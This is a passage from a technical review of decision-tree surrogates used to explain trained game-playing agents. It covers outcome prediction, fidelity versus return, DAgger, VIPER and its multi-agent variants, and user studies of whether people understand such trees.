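| Score on real test episodes | Outcome tree from real episodes | Outcome tree from imagined episodes | Strategy tree from real episodes | Strategy tree from imagined episodes |
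|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.92% | 85.91% | 78.36% | 75.52% |
| Balanced accuracy | 65.86% | 63.07% | 43.62% | 37.76% |

The outcome tree from real episodes has an accuracy of 86.92%, 21 points above its balanced accuracy, because one outcome is much more common than the other and the tree misses most of the rarer ones. These scores imply that the common outcome makes up at least 81% of the test episodes. If 850 of 1,000 episodes had the common outcome, the tree would be right about roughly 816 of those and 54 of the other 150, or 870 in all, whereas always predicting the common outcome would be right 850 times. If the common outcome made up more than 87% of episodes, the tree would do worse than always predicting it. The tree's balanced accuracy is well above 50%, so it did learn something from the starting states, but its accuracy makes it look much better than it is.

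Some of the errors must be due to chance, because the adversary moves partly at random. Replaying each starting state in the world model would give an estimate of how many are, and would take little compute.

Fitting the outcome tree to imagined episodes instead of real ones lowered accuracy by only one point and balanced accuracy by about three points. This is promising for analysts whose real games are slow or expensive, but a tree fitted this way can also reproduce the world model's mistakes. The strategy trees from real and imagined episodes had similar accuracies but ordered their conditions differently.

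The paper prints two trees, both of them strategy trees. In one of their rules, the agent goes straight for the goal if it is closer to the goal than to the fuel pod nearest the goal. The paper gives the outcome tree's accuracy but not the tree itself, so readers can't check its rules.

### Scripted players in Citadels

In *Tree-Based Learning for Game Outcome Prediction*, Bonelli, Santos and colleagues (2025) studied Citadels, a board game in which players compete to build the districts of a city. Six of their agents follow hand-written rules based on human styles of play and a seventh plays at random, so none of them learns or searches. The agents played 11,550 five-player games, which supplied 98,517 positions, each labelled by whether the player to move went on to win.

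A random forest had the highest accuracy, 77.6%. The best single tree had no depth limit and reached 76.5%, while a tree of depth 6 reached 75.8%. Always predicting a loss would be right for 61.4% of positions. Bonelli and colleagues describe a trade-off in which deeper trees are more accurate but less transparent, but removing the depth limit added less than one percentage point of accuracy. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they tuned the deeper tree for accuracy and the shallower one for precision (how often a predicted win is correct). The deeper tree also found more of the wins, 62% against 56%. Even the shallower tree could be hard to read, since a tree of depth 6 can have 64 leaves.

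The positions come from all stages of the game. Accuracy starts slightly above 60%, about the overall accuracy of always predicting a loss, and rises above 85% near the end. The most important feature is the number of districts the player has built. The game ends when somebody completes seven, so late in the game the models largely measure who is closest to finishing, much like the esports predictions described earlier.

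The percentages at the leaves probably overstate a player's chances in an ordinary game. A five-player game has one winner, so about 20% of positions should belong to eventual winners if all players are recorded equally often, but in these data the share is 38.6%. The 30 features also don't identify the agents, although the strongest scripted agent won 37% of its games and the random one won under 4%. The rules therefore average over this mix of players and could change with a different one.

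### Searching players across many games

*Towards a Characterisation of Monte-Carlo Tree Search Performance in Different Games* uses 60 searching agents and one that plays at random, none of which learns before play. The searching agents combine four ways of choosing which moves to explore, three settings for how widely to explore, and five ways of simulating the rest of a game. Each has one second per move. About 500,000 processor-core hours were enough for only about a tenth of the planned plays.

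The researchers removed the random agent's games and kept only two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, which left 118,205 plays of 1,376 games. Their trees have a depth of up to 10 and predict the first player's payoff (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) from features of the game and both agents. In each test, they left one game out of the fitting and predicted its results. The average error was 0.465 for the trees, 0.434 for random forests and 0.585 for always predicting the overall average.

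The trees therefore removed about a fifth of the error on games they had never seen, a real but modest improvement. They are too large to serve as readable summaries, since a tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves. To find out which features mattered, the researchers instead applied SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features, to a forest. The most influential feature was the first player's advantage when both sides play at random. This property of the game helped to predict results whichever searching agents were playing.

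The next four features concern the agents. Agents that stopped their simulated games after zero or four moves tended to lose, because they could not judge an unfinished position. An agent with a trained network for judging positions might do well with the same setting. This pattern therefore depends on how these agents work, although the analysis also found one that may carry over to other players.

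### Recent work without outcome trees

There appear to be no outcome trees from 2025 or 2026 for two-sided games between trained agents, and none from any year for games between language models. Several recent studies come close. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025) trains language models to play Werewolf, in which villagers try to identify the werewolves hidden among them, and gives win rates for each pairing of models. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (2026) predicts what a language-model agent will do next in bargaining games, so it is closer to an action tree. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates written hypotheses about agents that play the strategy game Diplomacy.

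In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), a language model compares successful and failed attempts and writes a rulebook, but the games are single-player puzzles such as Minesweeper. *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics* (Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues, 2025) adapts existing explanation methods to learned air-combat agents. *Learning Combat Outcomes in Creative Assembly’s Total War* (Kwan and Cakmak, 2025) predicts which of two units will win a fight in a commercial strategy game, for use by the game itself.

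Having too few games is one likely obstacle to building outcome trees for language models. The best model in *Multi-agent KTO* won 61% of 100 head-to-head games, and a tree that divided 100 games among its leaves would have too few in each leaf to give reliable percentages. Another obstacle is that much of what happens in Werewolf or Diplomacy is conversation, which somebody has to turn into features before a tree can use it.

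### Rules of the game and habits of the players

A rule such as "the attacker wins with six or more units" is open to the same doubt as the courier's four-square mark, because the threshold may come from the rules of the game or from the habits of one trained defender. In most games nobody knows which, but some games have a mathematical solution that can be used to find out.

*Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (2017) uses one of these. The attacker tries to move at least one piece up to level $K$. On each turn the attacker divides the pieces into two groups, the defender destroys one group, and the pieces in the other group move up a level. If the defender chooses groups at random, a piece at level $l$ survives to the top with probability

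$$2^{-(K-l)}.$$

With five levels to climb, a piece at the bottom has a 1 in 32 chance of reaching the top. If there are fewer than 32 pieces, all at the bottom, the expected number that reach the top is below 1. The attacker therefore can't have a strategy that always wins, because it would always get at least one piece to the top. One side must be able to force a win in this game, so the defender can. With 32 pieces, the attacker can force a win by always dividing them equally, which leaves 16 after the first turn, then 8, 4, 2 and finally 1 at the top.

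The threshold under perfect play is therefore 32 pieces. If a tree fitted to two trained agents puts the threshold at 24, the defender is losing games it could have won; if it puts the threshold at 40, the attacker is. Either number would be correct for that pair of agents but could change with more training. If the pieces start at different levels, the relevant feature is the sum of their survival probabilities rather than the number of pieces. An ordinary tree can use this weighted sum only if the analyst records it.

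### How much the opponent and the training run matter

*The MAL Simulator* (2026) provides direct evidence that results depend on the opponent. It simulates attacks on computer networks, and its defenders collected significantly less return against an unfamiliar attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The search-based attackers took the available routes about equally often, but the trained attacker preferred a route through software vulnerabilities, which is faster and has fewer steps that a defender can observe. One of the search-based attackers never reached a goal, while the trained attacker reached the most. An outcome tree fitted only to games against the unsuccessful attacker would have a single leaf, "the defender wins", and that rule would fail against the trained attacker.

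The win rate of the air-combat agent in *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) varied similarly, from 53% to nearly 86% across eight opponents it hadn't faced in training. This difference is far too large to be due to chance.

The same study trained its agent ten times. Some runs reached a success rate of 90% over 100 test fights and others 80%, but chance alone could explain this gap. If ten agents would each win 85% of fights in the long run, their best and worst results over 100 fights would typically differ by about 11 points. Measuring the real differences between runs would take thousands of test fights per agent. The researchers analysed only the best agent, as developers usually do, so any rules fitted to its games would describe the best of ten runs rather than a typical one.

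An agent may also lose because it rarely met a situation in training. A defender that seldom faced more than eight attacking units, for example, may lose to nine. A tree would correctly record that nine units win, but the rule could stop holding after a few more hours of training against larger forces. Rules for searching agents can depend on the time allowed per move in much the same way, so a rule found at one second per move may fail at ten.

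### Keeping the rules that survive

An analyst can find out how far a rule extends by repeating the analysis with different agents:

1. Train several attackers and several defenders, each from a different random seed (the number that determines the random choices in a training run).
2. Save checkpoints, which are copies of each agent at different points in its training.
3. Play every attacker against every defender from the same starting conditions, and include some scripted opponents, some searching ones and some trained specifically to exploit the agent.
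4. Fit a new tree for each pairing, and check the original rules against the new games.
5. Keep the rules that hold in nearly every pairing, and report where the others fail.

Suppose each of three attackers plays each of three defenders with 1 to 10 attacking units. For each pairing, the analyst finds the smallest attacking force that wins most of its games, and every larger force also wins most of its games.

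| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Attacker 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Attacker 3 | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The rule "the attacker wins with six or more units" holds in only five of the nine pairings. In all nine, the attacker wins with nine or more units and the defender wins against four or fewer. Between five and eight units, the result depends on which agents are playing. Defender 3 accounts for most of the variation, since every attacker needs two or three more units against it. The analyst could fit an action tree to see what Defender 3 does differently.

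Another option is to pool the games and include each agent's identity as a feature. If the tree then splits on "the defender is Defender 3", readers can see that the outcome depends on the defender. Without that feature, the leaves would average over all three defenders and hide the dependence.

More games can't make up for too few training runs. A million games between the agents in the table would still involve only three attackers and three defenders. Checkpoints from one run show whether a threshold is still changing, but they don't count as separate runs because they share most of their training. Suppose the analyst trains ten entirely new pairs and a rule holds for all of them. If the rule failed for a share $f$ of all possible pairs, the chance of seeing no failure in ten would be $(1-f)^{10}$. This chance falls to 5% when $f$ is about 26%, so the rule could still plausibly fail for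 a quarter of pairs. With 30 new pairs, the chance falls to 5% when $f$ is about 10%.

That many runs can take a long time. One run of the dogfight agent took about 11 hours, so 30 pairs of runs would take about 660 hours, or nearly four weeks, on one computer. Li and colleagues also mention that training their fleets took so long that it was hard to show that the results were stable.

Even a rule that holds in every run may reflect a weakness that all the agents share. Agents trained with the same algorithm and rewards may all overlook the same tactic. The defenders in *The MAL Simulator* had faced several search-based attackers, but none favoured the route the trained attacker used. Varying the kind of opponent is therefore at least as important as adding seeds.

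### Following events during the game

An outcome tree based on starting conditions leaves out everything that happens between the start and the result. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) explain wins and losses by tracking these intermediate events in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*. They studied two learned defenders from CAGE Challenge 2, a competition in which agents protect a simulated computer network against attackers that follow fixed rules.

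Claypoole and colleagues simplified the long list of possible states and actions, then tracked important events, such as the attacker breaking into a machine and the defender clearing it. The defenders generally cleared a machine within one or two time steps of a break-in. They also compared the state of the network before and after each action, and found that certain important actions were ineffective between 40% and 99% of the time. Decoy services, fake programs meant to attract attacks, blocked up to 94% of the exploits that would have given the attacker privileged access immediately.

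Neither kind of tree would easily reveal an ineffective action. An action tree might show exactly when a defender tries to clean a machine but not that the attempt usually has no effect, and an outcome tree might identify which networks are hard to defend but not how the defence fails. Event counts are also easier to check, since anyone can replay an episode and see whether the machine was cleared.

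Event counts still depend on who is playing. The decoy figure comes from games between these defenders and these scripted attackers, and a trained attacker might learn to avoid decoys. A high blocking rate also does not show that decoys determine who wins, because a blocked attacker may try another route. An analyst could record the number of break-ins and the average clearing time up to a fixed point in each game, and include them as inputs to an outcome tree alongside the starting conditions. If slow clearing predicts defeat even among games with the same starting conditions, it is worth testing whether a faster defender would win more often.

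## Benchmarks of trees fitted to an agent's actions

An analyst would fit an action tree to Defender 3's moves to find out what it does differently. The program chooses questions as it does for an outcome tree, and each leaf predicts the most common action among its cases. If the action is a number, such as a throttle setting, the leaf predicts the average.

Most benchmarks report both fidelity and return. When a tree plays in the agent's place, its return is often much lower than one would expect from its fidelity.

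### Small errors that add up

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trace the problem to the states in the data. Suppose a tree disagrees with the agent in 1% of the states the agent visits, and a game lasts 50 moves. The tree may average more than one mistake every two games, because the first mistake can take the game to a state the agent never reached. The tree has no data there, so it may keep making mistakes until the game ends.

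For an error rate $\varepsilon$ and a game of $T$ moves, the chance of a first mistake is at most $T\varepsilon$, and at most $T$ mistakes can follow from it. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most $T^2\varepsilon$, or 25 per game in this example. The actual number is usually lower. With the same values, a sequence-prediction example that Ross and colleagues cite gives about 9 mistakes, still far more than half a mistake.

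In *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025) fitted trees of depth 4 to neural networks that control seven sets of traffic lights in a simulation of Ingolstadt. The networks had an average queue-length score of 23, where lower is better. Trees fitted only to records of the networks' own runs scored 169. Trees scored 21.5 when the fitting data included states that the trees themselves had reached, although that method also gave some states more weight than others.

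### Adding the states that the tree reaches

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Applied to a tree, it works as follows:

1. The agent plays some games, and the analyst fits a tree to its states and actions.
2. The tree plays some games, and the analyst records every state it reaches.
3. The analyst queries the agent's policy for the action it would take in each of those states.
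4. The analyst adds these cases to all the earlier ones and fits a new tree.
5. After many rounds of steps 2 to 4, the analyst keeps the tree that performs best in fresh games.

Suppose that in the courier game the tree steers the guard into a corner that the trained agent never visits. The trained agent's games contain no example of how to get out. One round of DAgger adds that corner to the data, labelled with the move the trained agent would make there.

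Step 3 requires access to the policy, so DAgger can't be used with game logs alone. The agent may also choose poor actions in states it rarely met in training. A leaf that covers only such states describes what the agent would do there, but a reader could mistake this for something the agent does regularly.

DAgger's guarantee replaces $T^2\varepsilon$ with roughly $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate of the best available tree on all the states collected and $u$ is the most points one wrong move can lose if the agent takes over immediately afterwards. If the agent can always limit that loss to 2 points, the bound on the total loss over 50 moves at a 1% error rate is about 1 point. If a single wrong move can forfeit the rest of the game, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than $T^2\varepsilon$.

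### When one move decides the game

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, the paper that introduced VIPER, gives an example where agreement with the agent is a poor guide to return. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. A step down from the square just before the left end leads to a prize. The right end holds a slightly smaller prize, and the left end holds nothing.

Suppose each half of the corridor is 49 squares long. In the paper's formula, the first prize is then worth 150 points and the second between 149 and 150. The trained agent walks 48 squares to the left and steps down. Two trees with a single leaf each do the following:

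| Tree | Moves | Moves that match the agent's | Fidelity | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 50 | 49 | 98% | 0 |
| Always go right | 50 | 1 | 2% | More than 149 |

The first tree matches all of the agent's actions except the step down, which is the only one that matters for the return. The second matches almost none of them but still achieves over 99% of the agent's return. Even so, the first tree better describes where the agent is heading.

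VIPER follows the same steps as DAgger but gives more weight to states where a mistake would be expensive. Let $V(s)$ be the return the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q(s,a)$ the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ first and then plays as usual. The weight of a state is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

which is the difference between the agent's normal prospects and its prospects after the worst possible move. Before fitting each tree, VIPER draws a new sample of the collected cases in proportion to these weights. Suppose the guard has a 90% chance of winning from a certain state and an 88% chance after its worst move there. The weight is 0.02. If the courier is two squares from the exit and the worst move would cut the guard's chance from 90% to 10%, the weight is 0.8, so the fitting program sees that state 40 times as often.

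The formula is based on the worst possible move, which may not be the one the tree is likely to make. In the corridor, stepping down in the wrong place ends the episode with no reward. Every square on the agent's path therefore has a weight of 150, so the weighting does not highlight the decisive square. A tree that could split once on position would solve the problem anyway.

### What VIPER's guarantee assumes

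*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* first proves that a tree's return falls short of the agent's by exactly the sum of $V(s) - Q(s,\hat{\pi}(s))$ over the states the tree visits, where $\hat{\pi}(s)$ is the tree's move. In the corridor, the first tree makes one mistake that loses 150 points, while the second makes 49 mistakes that together lose less than one point. An analyst with access to $Q$ can calculate this sum for any tree and see which leaves lose the most.

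The guarantee itself is a bound. If $R$ stands for return, the best tree from $N$ rounds satisfies, with high probability,

$$R(\hat{\pi}) \ge R(\pi^*) - T\varepsilon_N - \tilde{O}(1),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the agent's policy, $\varepsilon_N$ is the smallest average weighted error that any permitted tree could achieve on the collected states, and the last term hardly grows with the length of the game. Unlike DAgger's bound, this one has no factor $u$, because the weights already include the cost of mistakes.

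However, the proof requires a measure of error that is convex in the model's parameters, which roughly means that gradual improvement can't get stuck at a poor solution. Trees don't meet this condition, so the theorem covers a more general method called Q-DAgger, and VIPER is a heuristic based on it. The proof also uses the agent's true $Q$ values, but a trained network only estimates them. For agents without a $Q$ function, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability that the agent gives to each action. The number of rounds needed grows with the square of the game's length.

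The bound also doesn't give the number of nodes needed to make $\varepsilon_N$ small. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) makes the related criticism that a tree extracted by VIPER plays badly whenever no permitted tree can approximate the agent well.

Weighting may also make a small tree describe the agent's routine behavior less accurately, because splits used for critical states leave fewer for routine ones. An analyst interested in routine behavior should also fit an unweighted tree.

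### How many nodes good play takes

In the Atari game Pong, the first player to 21 points wins, so the best possible return is 21 and a return of 0 means breaking even. The VIPER paper reports the smallest tree that reached each level of return, for trees that use features such as the position and speed of the ball.

| Return | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
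| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The weighting clearly helps, but raising the return from 20 to a perfect 21 takes six times as many nodes, and even 127 nodes are a lot to read. The 31-node tree is readable, but it wins only as many points as it loses, while the network it imitates wins every point. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance of size and return, so smaller trees may sometimes do as well.

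Other tasks need very different numbers of nodes. A three-node tree gets a perfect score in cart-pole, where the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, and a 31-node tree plays a simplified version of Pong perfectly. In half-cheetah, where a simulated two-legged body learns to run, a tree needed 9,757 nodes to reach a return of 4,014, 96% of the network's 4,189. Half-cheetah's actions are continuous, and a tree whose leaves each give one fixed action needs many leaves to imitate smooth movement.

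### Trees for teams

Agents that work together are harder to replace with trees, because each tree has to work despite its teammates' mistakes. *MAVIPER* compares two ways of extending VIPER to several agents. The simpler one, IVIPER, fits a tree for one agent at a time while the original networks control all the others, and treats the teammates as part of the environment.

MAVIPER grows the trees for a whole team together, one level at a time. Before choosing a question for one agent's tree, it estimates what the other agents' finished trees would do in each state. It removes states where too few of the trees would choose the same action as their networks, since one agent's correct move helps little if its teammates choose wrong ones. When it collects new states, trees control the whole team.

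The difference matters most in a game called physical deception. Two defenders must cover two targets at the same time, while an adversary tries to reach the real target without knowing which one it is. The networks covered both targets in 90% of episodes against a network-controlled adversary. At depth 4, MAVIPER's trees did so in 76% of episodes, IVIPER's in 32%, and trees fitted only to the networks' records in 26%. MAVIPER's rate stayed between 76% and 79% against four other adversaries, each controlled by a tree from a different method.

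The features the trees use may explain the gap. The two MAVIPER defenders usually relied on features of different targets. Both IVIPER defenders relied mostly on features of the real target, so they tended to leave the other one uncovered. MAVIPER's division of labour may not come from the original networks, however, because joint fitting encourages the trees to coordinate, and the study measures how well the trees play rather than how closely they match the networks. IVIPER is the more natural choice for describing a single agent. With a depth limit of 6, replacing one agent with its IVIPER tree kept over 75% of its team's performance in nearly every setting.

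MAVIPER is also slow. Chen and colleagues developed a faster method, HYDRAVIPER, which weights each state by how much the team's average prospects would fall if its members chose the worst combination of moves. It fits each of the team's trees separately, but on the same weighted sample. It also needs fewer simulated games, because it collects fewer new ones when most of the existing data are useful and concentrates its test games on the most promising trees.

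The comparison covers physical deception, cooperative navigation (three agents spread out to cover three targets), and two traffic simulations, one with three intersections in Cologne and one with seven in Ingolstadt. Each agent's tree has a depth of at most 4, so it has at most 16 leaves. The table gives the average score, with the fitting time in brackets.

| Task | Networks | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
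|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation (lower is better) | 122.7 | 160.9 (41 min) | 144.4 (353 min) | 144.5 (3 min) |
| Physical deception (higher is better) | 8.2 | 6.9 (34 min) | 7.7 (196 min) | 7.7 (20 min) |
| Cologne queues (lower is better) | 18.9 | 22.1 (564 min) | 25.9 (625 min) | 16.7 (228 min) |
| Ingolstadt queues (lower is better) | 23.0 | 21.5 (1,262 min) | 24.3 (872 min) | 19.8 (187 min) |

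HYDRAVIPER matches MAVIPER in the first two tasks and is about 100 times faster in one and 10 times faster in the other. In the traffic tasks, it scores better than both alternatives, though the uncertainty ranges partly overlap. With a tenth of the simulated games, it still scores 18.8 in Cologne after 31 minutes.

In Ingolstadt its trees also beat the networks by more than the margin of error. The better performance is useful for traffic control, but it makes the trees doubtful evidence about what the networks do, as with the regression that outscored its agent in LunarLander.

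Trees of depth 4 performed best in all four tasks. In cooperative navigation, they beat trees of depth 2 and 3 and did slightly better than those of depth 5. Chen and colleagues suspect that they collected too little data to coordinate the deeper trees. Team size is another constraint, since the seven Ingolstadt intersections have 1,944 possible combinations of moves. Dividing the intersections into two groups of neighbours left at most 72 combinations per group and cut the fitting time by a fifth, with no loss of performance.

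### Grouping states by more than the action

An ordinary action tree treats two states as alike if the agent does the same thing in both, even if it is about to win in one and lose in the other. Bewley and Lawry (2021), in *TRIPLETREE*, fit a single tree to three properties of each state:

- The action the agent takes.
- The value of the state, meaning the total reward the agent goes on to collect, with later rewards counting for less.
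- The change in each feature from this time step to the next.

For every candidate question, the program works out how much the question reduces the variation in each property. It divides each reduction by the variation in the whole data set, so that the three are on the same scale, and adds them up:

$$Q^* = \theta_A\frac{Q_A}{I_A} + \theta_V\frac{Q_V}{I_V} + \theta_D\frac{Q_D}{I_D}.$$

Here $Q$ is the reduction, $I$ is the original variation, and the subscripts stand for action, value and change. The analyst chooses the weights $\theta$. Setting the value and change weights to zero gives an ordinary action tree.

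Each leaf in TripleTree predicts all three properties and stores how often the agent moves from it to each other leaf, so the tree can show typical routes through the game. TripleTree needs only an ordered record of states, actions and rewards, so it is suitable when the analyst can't query the policy.

Bewley and Lawry first tested the method on a vehicle that drives back and forth along a straight road, using trees with up to 200 leaves. When the properties were weighted equally, the tree predicted actions almost as well, once it had enough leaves, as one fitted to actions alone. The difference was largest at around 50 to 100 leaves, so describing several properties at once reduces the accuracy of action predictions most when the tree is fairly small. Sharing the tree reduced the accuracy of value predictions more than that of action predictions.

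Their second test used 100,000 observations of an agent that lands a spacecraft. They chose a tree with 450 leaves, or 899 nodes, because larger ones did not predict new data noticeably better. That is too many rules to read one by one, so they plotted the leaves as coloured regions. The plots showed that the agent collected more reward when it approached from the left. From the right it took a wider route and occasionally missed the landing zone, then had to shuffle along the ground. The task is symmetrical, so the difference must come from the agent.

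A low value in a leaf doesn't prove that the action there is a mistake, because the agent may already be in a bad position when it reaches that leaf.

### Fidelity and return in recent studies

A fidelity score also depends on which states the analyst used. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) fit their surrogates to very few states. They apply SHAP to the agent's choice in each state and group the states by feature contributions, using as many groups as there are actions. For every pair of groups, they find a state about equally far from both and query the agent for its action there. Ms. Pac-Man has 9 actions and therefore 36 pairs, while RoadRunner, another Atari game, has 18 actions and 153 pairs.

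A tree fitted to 36 cases can have at most 36 leaves, which keeps it fairly small, but so few cases provide little evidence about ordinary play. In RoadRunner, one tree agreed with its agent in only 54.7% of states and still collected a higher return. In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression agreed with its agent in 82.9% of states but played badly.

*ReShap*, a later method from Qian, Zhao and a third author, uses every state the agent visits in 1,000 episodes instead of selected states. The table shows each surrogate's return as a percentage of the agent's. PPO, DQN and A2C are the algorithms that trained the agents.

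| Agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | About 100% | 74.1% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | About 100% | 87.1% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% |

The trees do well in the Atari games but lose a good deal of return in LunarLander, including with the DQN agent described at the start. One likely reason is that Qian and colleagues stop at the first step of DAgger, so the training data has no examples of how to get back when the lander drifts off the agent's usual path. Running the remaining steps on the same agents would test this explanation.

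Linear regression, which predicts the number of the action and rounds it, failed almost completely in RoadRunner and LunarLander. A prediction halfway between actions 1 and 3 gives action 2, which may be unrelated to either because the numbers are only labels.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues' program, ORCAID, builds trees for continuous actions, the case in which a tree for half-cheetah needed nearly 10,000 nodes. It uses oblique splits, which test weighted sums of features, and each leaf contains a small linear formula for the action instead of a fixed value. The program stops dividing a group of states once one formula fits it well enough, removes features that contribute little, and merges neighbouring leaves where it can. It repeats this process in a DAgger loop.

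Because node counts understate the size of oblique trees, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues count parameters. With eight features and a single action, an oblique question can contain nine numbers and a leaf formula another nine. A tree with one question and two leaves may therefore have 27 numbers to read, about as many as an ordinary tree with nine or ten leaves. They report that across nine control tasks ORCAID was closer to the agent than earlier methods and also smaller, while still performing the task well. (They also used the extracted rules to improve the original agent, which is a form of intervention.)

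ORCAID clusters the visited states, which keeps the most frequent situations from dominating the data. *ReShap* leaves each state as frequent as it was in play, and VIPER favours states where a mistake would lose the most reward. A leaf may therefore cover half of one data set and a tenth of another, even for the same agent. This makes fidelity scores from different papers hard to compare, so an analyst should say which states a score refers to.

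The analyst should also check that a reported score was measured on the printed tree. *ReShap* prints its trees cut off at depth 3, with at most eight leaves, but its reported returns and fidelity scores come from the full trees. Parts of a printed tree may still be reliable. In the one for the PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man, a single leaf covers 76,141 states, and the agent took the predicted action in 99.7% of them. But the full tree's scores don't show how well the printed tree imitates the agent or how well it would play. Both are easy to measure by running the printed tree through the same tests.

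## Experiments on what people understand from a tree

Fidelity shows how well a tree imitates an agent, but only experiments with people can show whether anyone learns anything from reading it. Such experiments can measure three different things:

- **Following the tree:** the reader takes a given state through the questions and arrives at the right leaf.
- **Predicting the agent:** the reader says what the agent itself will do in a new state.
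- **Using the knowledge:** the reader makes better decisions, or relies on the agent when it is reliable and not otherwise.

Someone reading the guard's action tree in the courier game might follow every branch correctly but fail to predict the guard's actions once the tree is taken away, and not know how to slip past the guard.

### Following a tree for Ms. Pac-Man

Qian and Zhao gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning a decision tree fitted to an agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man. Each participant saw four game states and worked out which action the tree would output. The researchers recorded the answers and response times, and participants rated their trust in the tree at the end, from 1 (would not rely on it at all) to 5 (would rely on it fully). An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree's output, so the trial measured only whether people could follow the tree. Qian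 and Zhao conclude that their method substantially improves human understanding of agents, but they report no accuracy, response times or ratings.

In *ReShap*, 50 participants did the same task. Qian and colleagues show the answers, times and trust ratings in charts but draw no numerical conclusions from them. They do print the four questions. The second gives a value of 6,187.522 for feature 2, 765.015 for feature 4 and 6,892.513 for feature 12. With the tree from the earlier trial, a participant would answer it like this:

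1. Feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, so go left.
2. Feature 4 is at most 2,304.729, so go left.
3. Feature 2 is at most 6,694.608, so go left and answer "action 7".

This requires no knowledge of Ms. Pac-Man, so a high score would show that the tree's layout is clear, but not that participants had learned when the agent runs from a ghost.

The questions also don't fit the tree printed in *ReShap*, although Qian and colleagues say the questions are based on it. That tree starts by testing feature 13, and none of the four questions gives a value for feature 13. Participants therefore probably read the earlier tree, which was fitted to only 36 states. If so, the trial provides little evidence about the trees that *ReShap* proposes.

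Neither trial had a comparison group that saw a different explanation or no explanation, and four states can test at most four paths through a tree.

### From the tree to the agent

How well a reader can predict the agent by using the tree depends on the tree's fidelity as well as the reader's care. Suppose a reader gives the tree's answer in a share $a$ of states, and the tree matches the agent in a share $F$ of the same states. The share of the agent's actions that the reader predicts correctly then lies between

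$$a + F - 1 \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - |a - F|.$$

With $a = 95\%$ and $F = 80\%$, the reader is right about the agent between 75% and 85% of the time. The reader reaches 85% only if every misreading occurs in a state where the tree is wrong and happens to match the agent's action. The RoadRunner tree has a fidelity of 54.7%, so even someone who read it perfectly would be wrong about the agent in 45.3% of states.

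The wording of an explanation can hide this difference. Qian and colleagues used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn paths through their surrogates into prose. For the Ms. Pac-Man path traced earlier, the explanation attributes the agent's choice of action 7 to where three features stood relative to their thresholds. The thresholds belong to the tree, not the agent, but a reader given this explanation would have no reason to suspect that it describes a surrogate.

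In a fairer test of understanding, researchers would let people study the tree, take it away, and then score how well they predict the agent's moves in new states. A second group could spend the same time watching the agent play and then take the same test. If the group with the tree predicted no better, studying the tree would have helped them no more than watching the agent.

Trust ratings need a similar comparison, because an average rating of 4 out of 5 is a good result only if the tree is reliable. Researchers could give some participants a tree with 95% fidelity and others one with 55%, show both groups examples of the agent's moves, and check whether the second group trusts its tree less. It may not, since *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research suggesting that people can rely too much on explanations even when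 the system is wrong.

### Correct rules that made players worse

Ai and colleagues tested whether explanations improve people's own decisions. Their program learned a winning strategy for noughts and crosses in the form of logic rules rather than a tree. The rules use the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
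- To win in two moves, make a move that leaves you with exactly two pairs and your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
- To win in three moves, make a move that gives you exactly one pair. Once your opponent has blocked it, use the rule for winning in two.

Three early trials used noughts and crosses itself, with London undergraduates, German middle-school pupils and online workers. The explanations had no consistent effect. Ai and colleagues suspect that the adults already played too well to improve and that the pupils were overwhelmed.

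They then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players take turns to occupy nine territories on three islands. Each territory is marked with one or more resources. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These winning combinations match the lines in noughts and crosses but don't look like lines.

Participants chose moves in 15 positions before training and 15 afterwards. Each set had five positions that could be won in one move, five in two and five in three. The later positions were rotated or reflected versions of the earlier ones. During training, everyone chose between two moves in each of nine positions and was then told which was right. One group also received an explanation in words and pictures, based on the learned rules.

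The main analysis covers 58 online workers with middling scores before training, 29 who received explanations and 29 who did not. The explanations made no clear difference to one-move wins. The group with explanations did better on two-move wins (p = 0.028), but its performance on three-move wins fell after the explanations (p = 0.005). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. A strict correction for testing three types of position would require a p-value below 0.017, which only the three-move result meets, so the evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit. A separate analysis of nine students, only two of whom had no explanations, was too small to support a conclusion.

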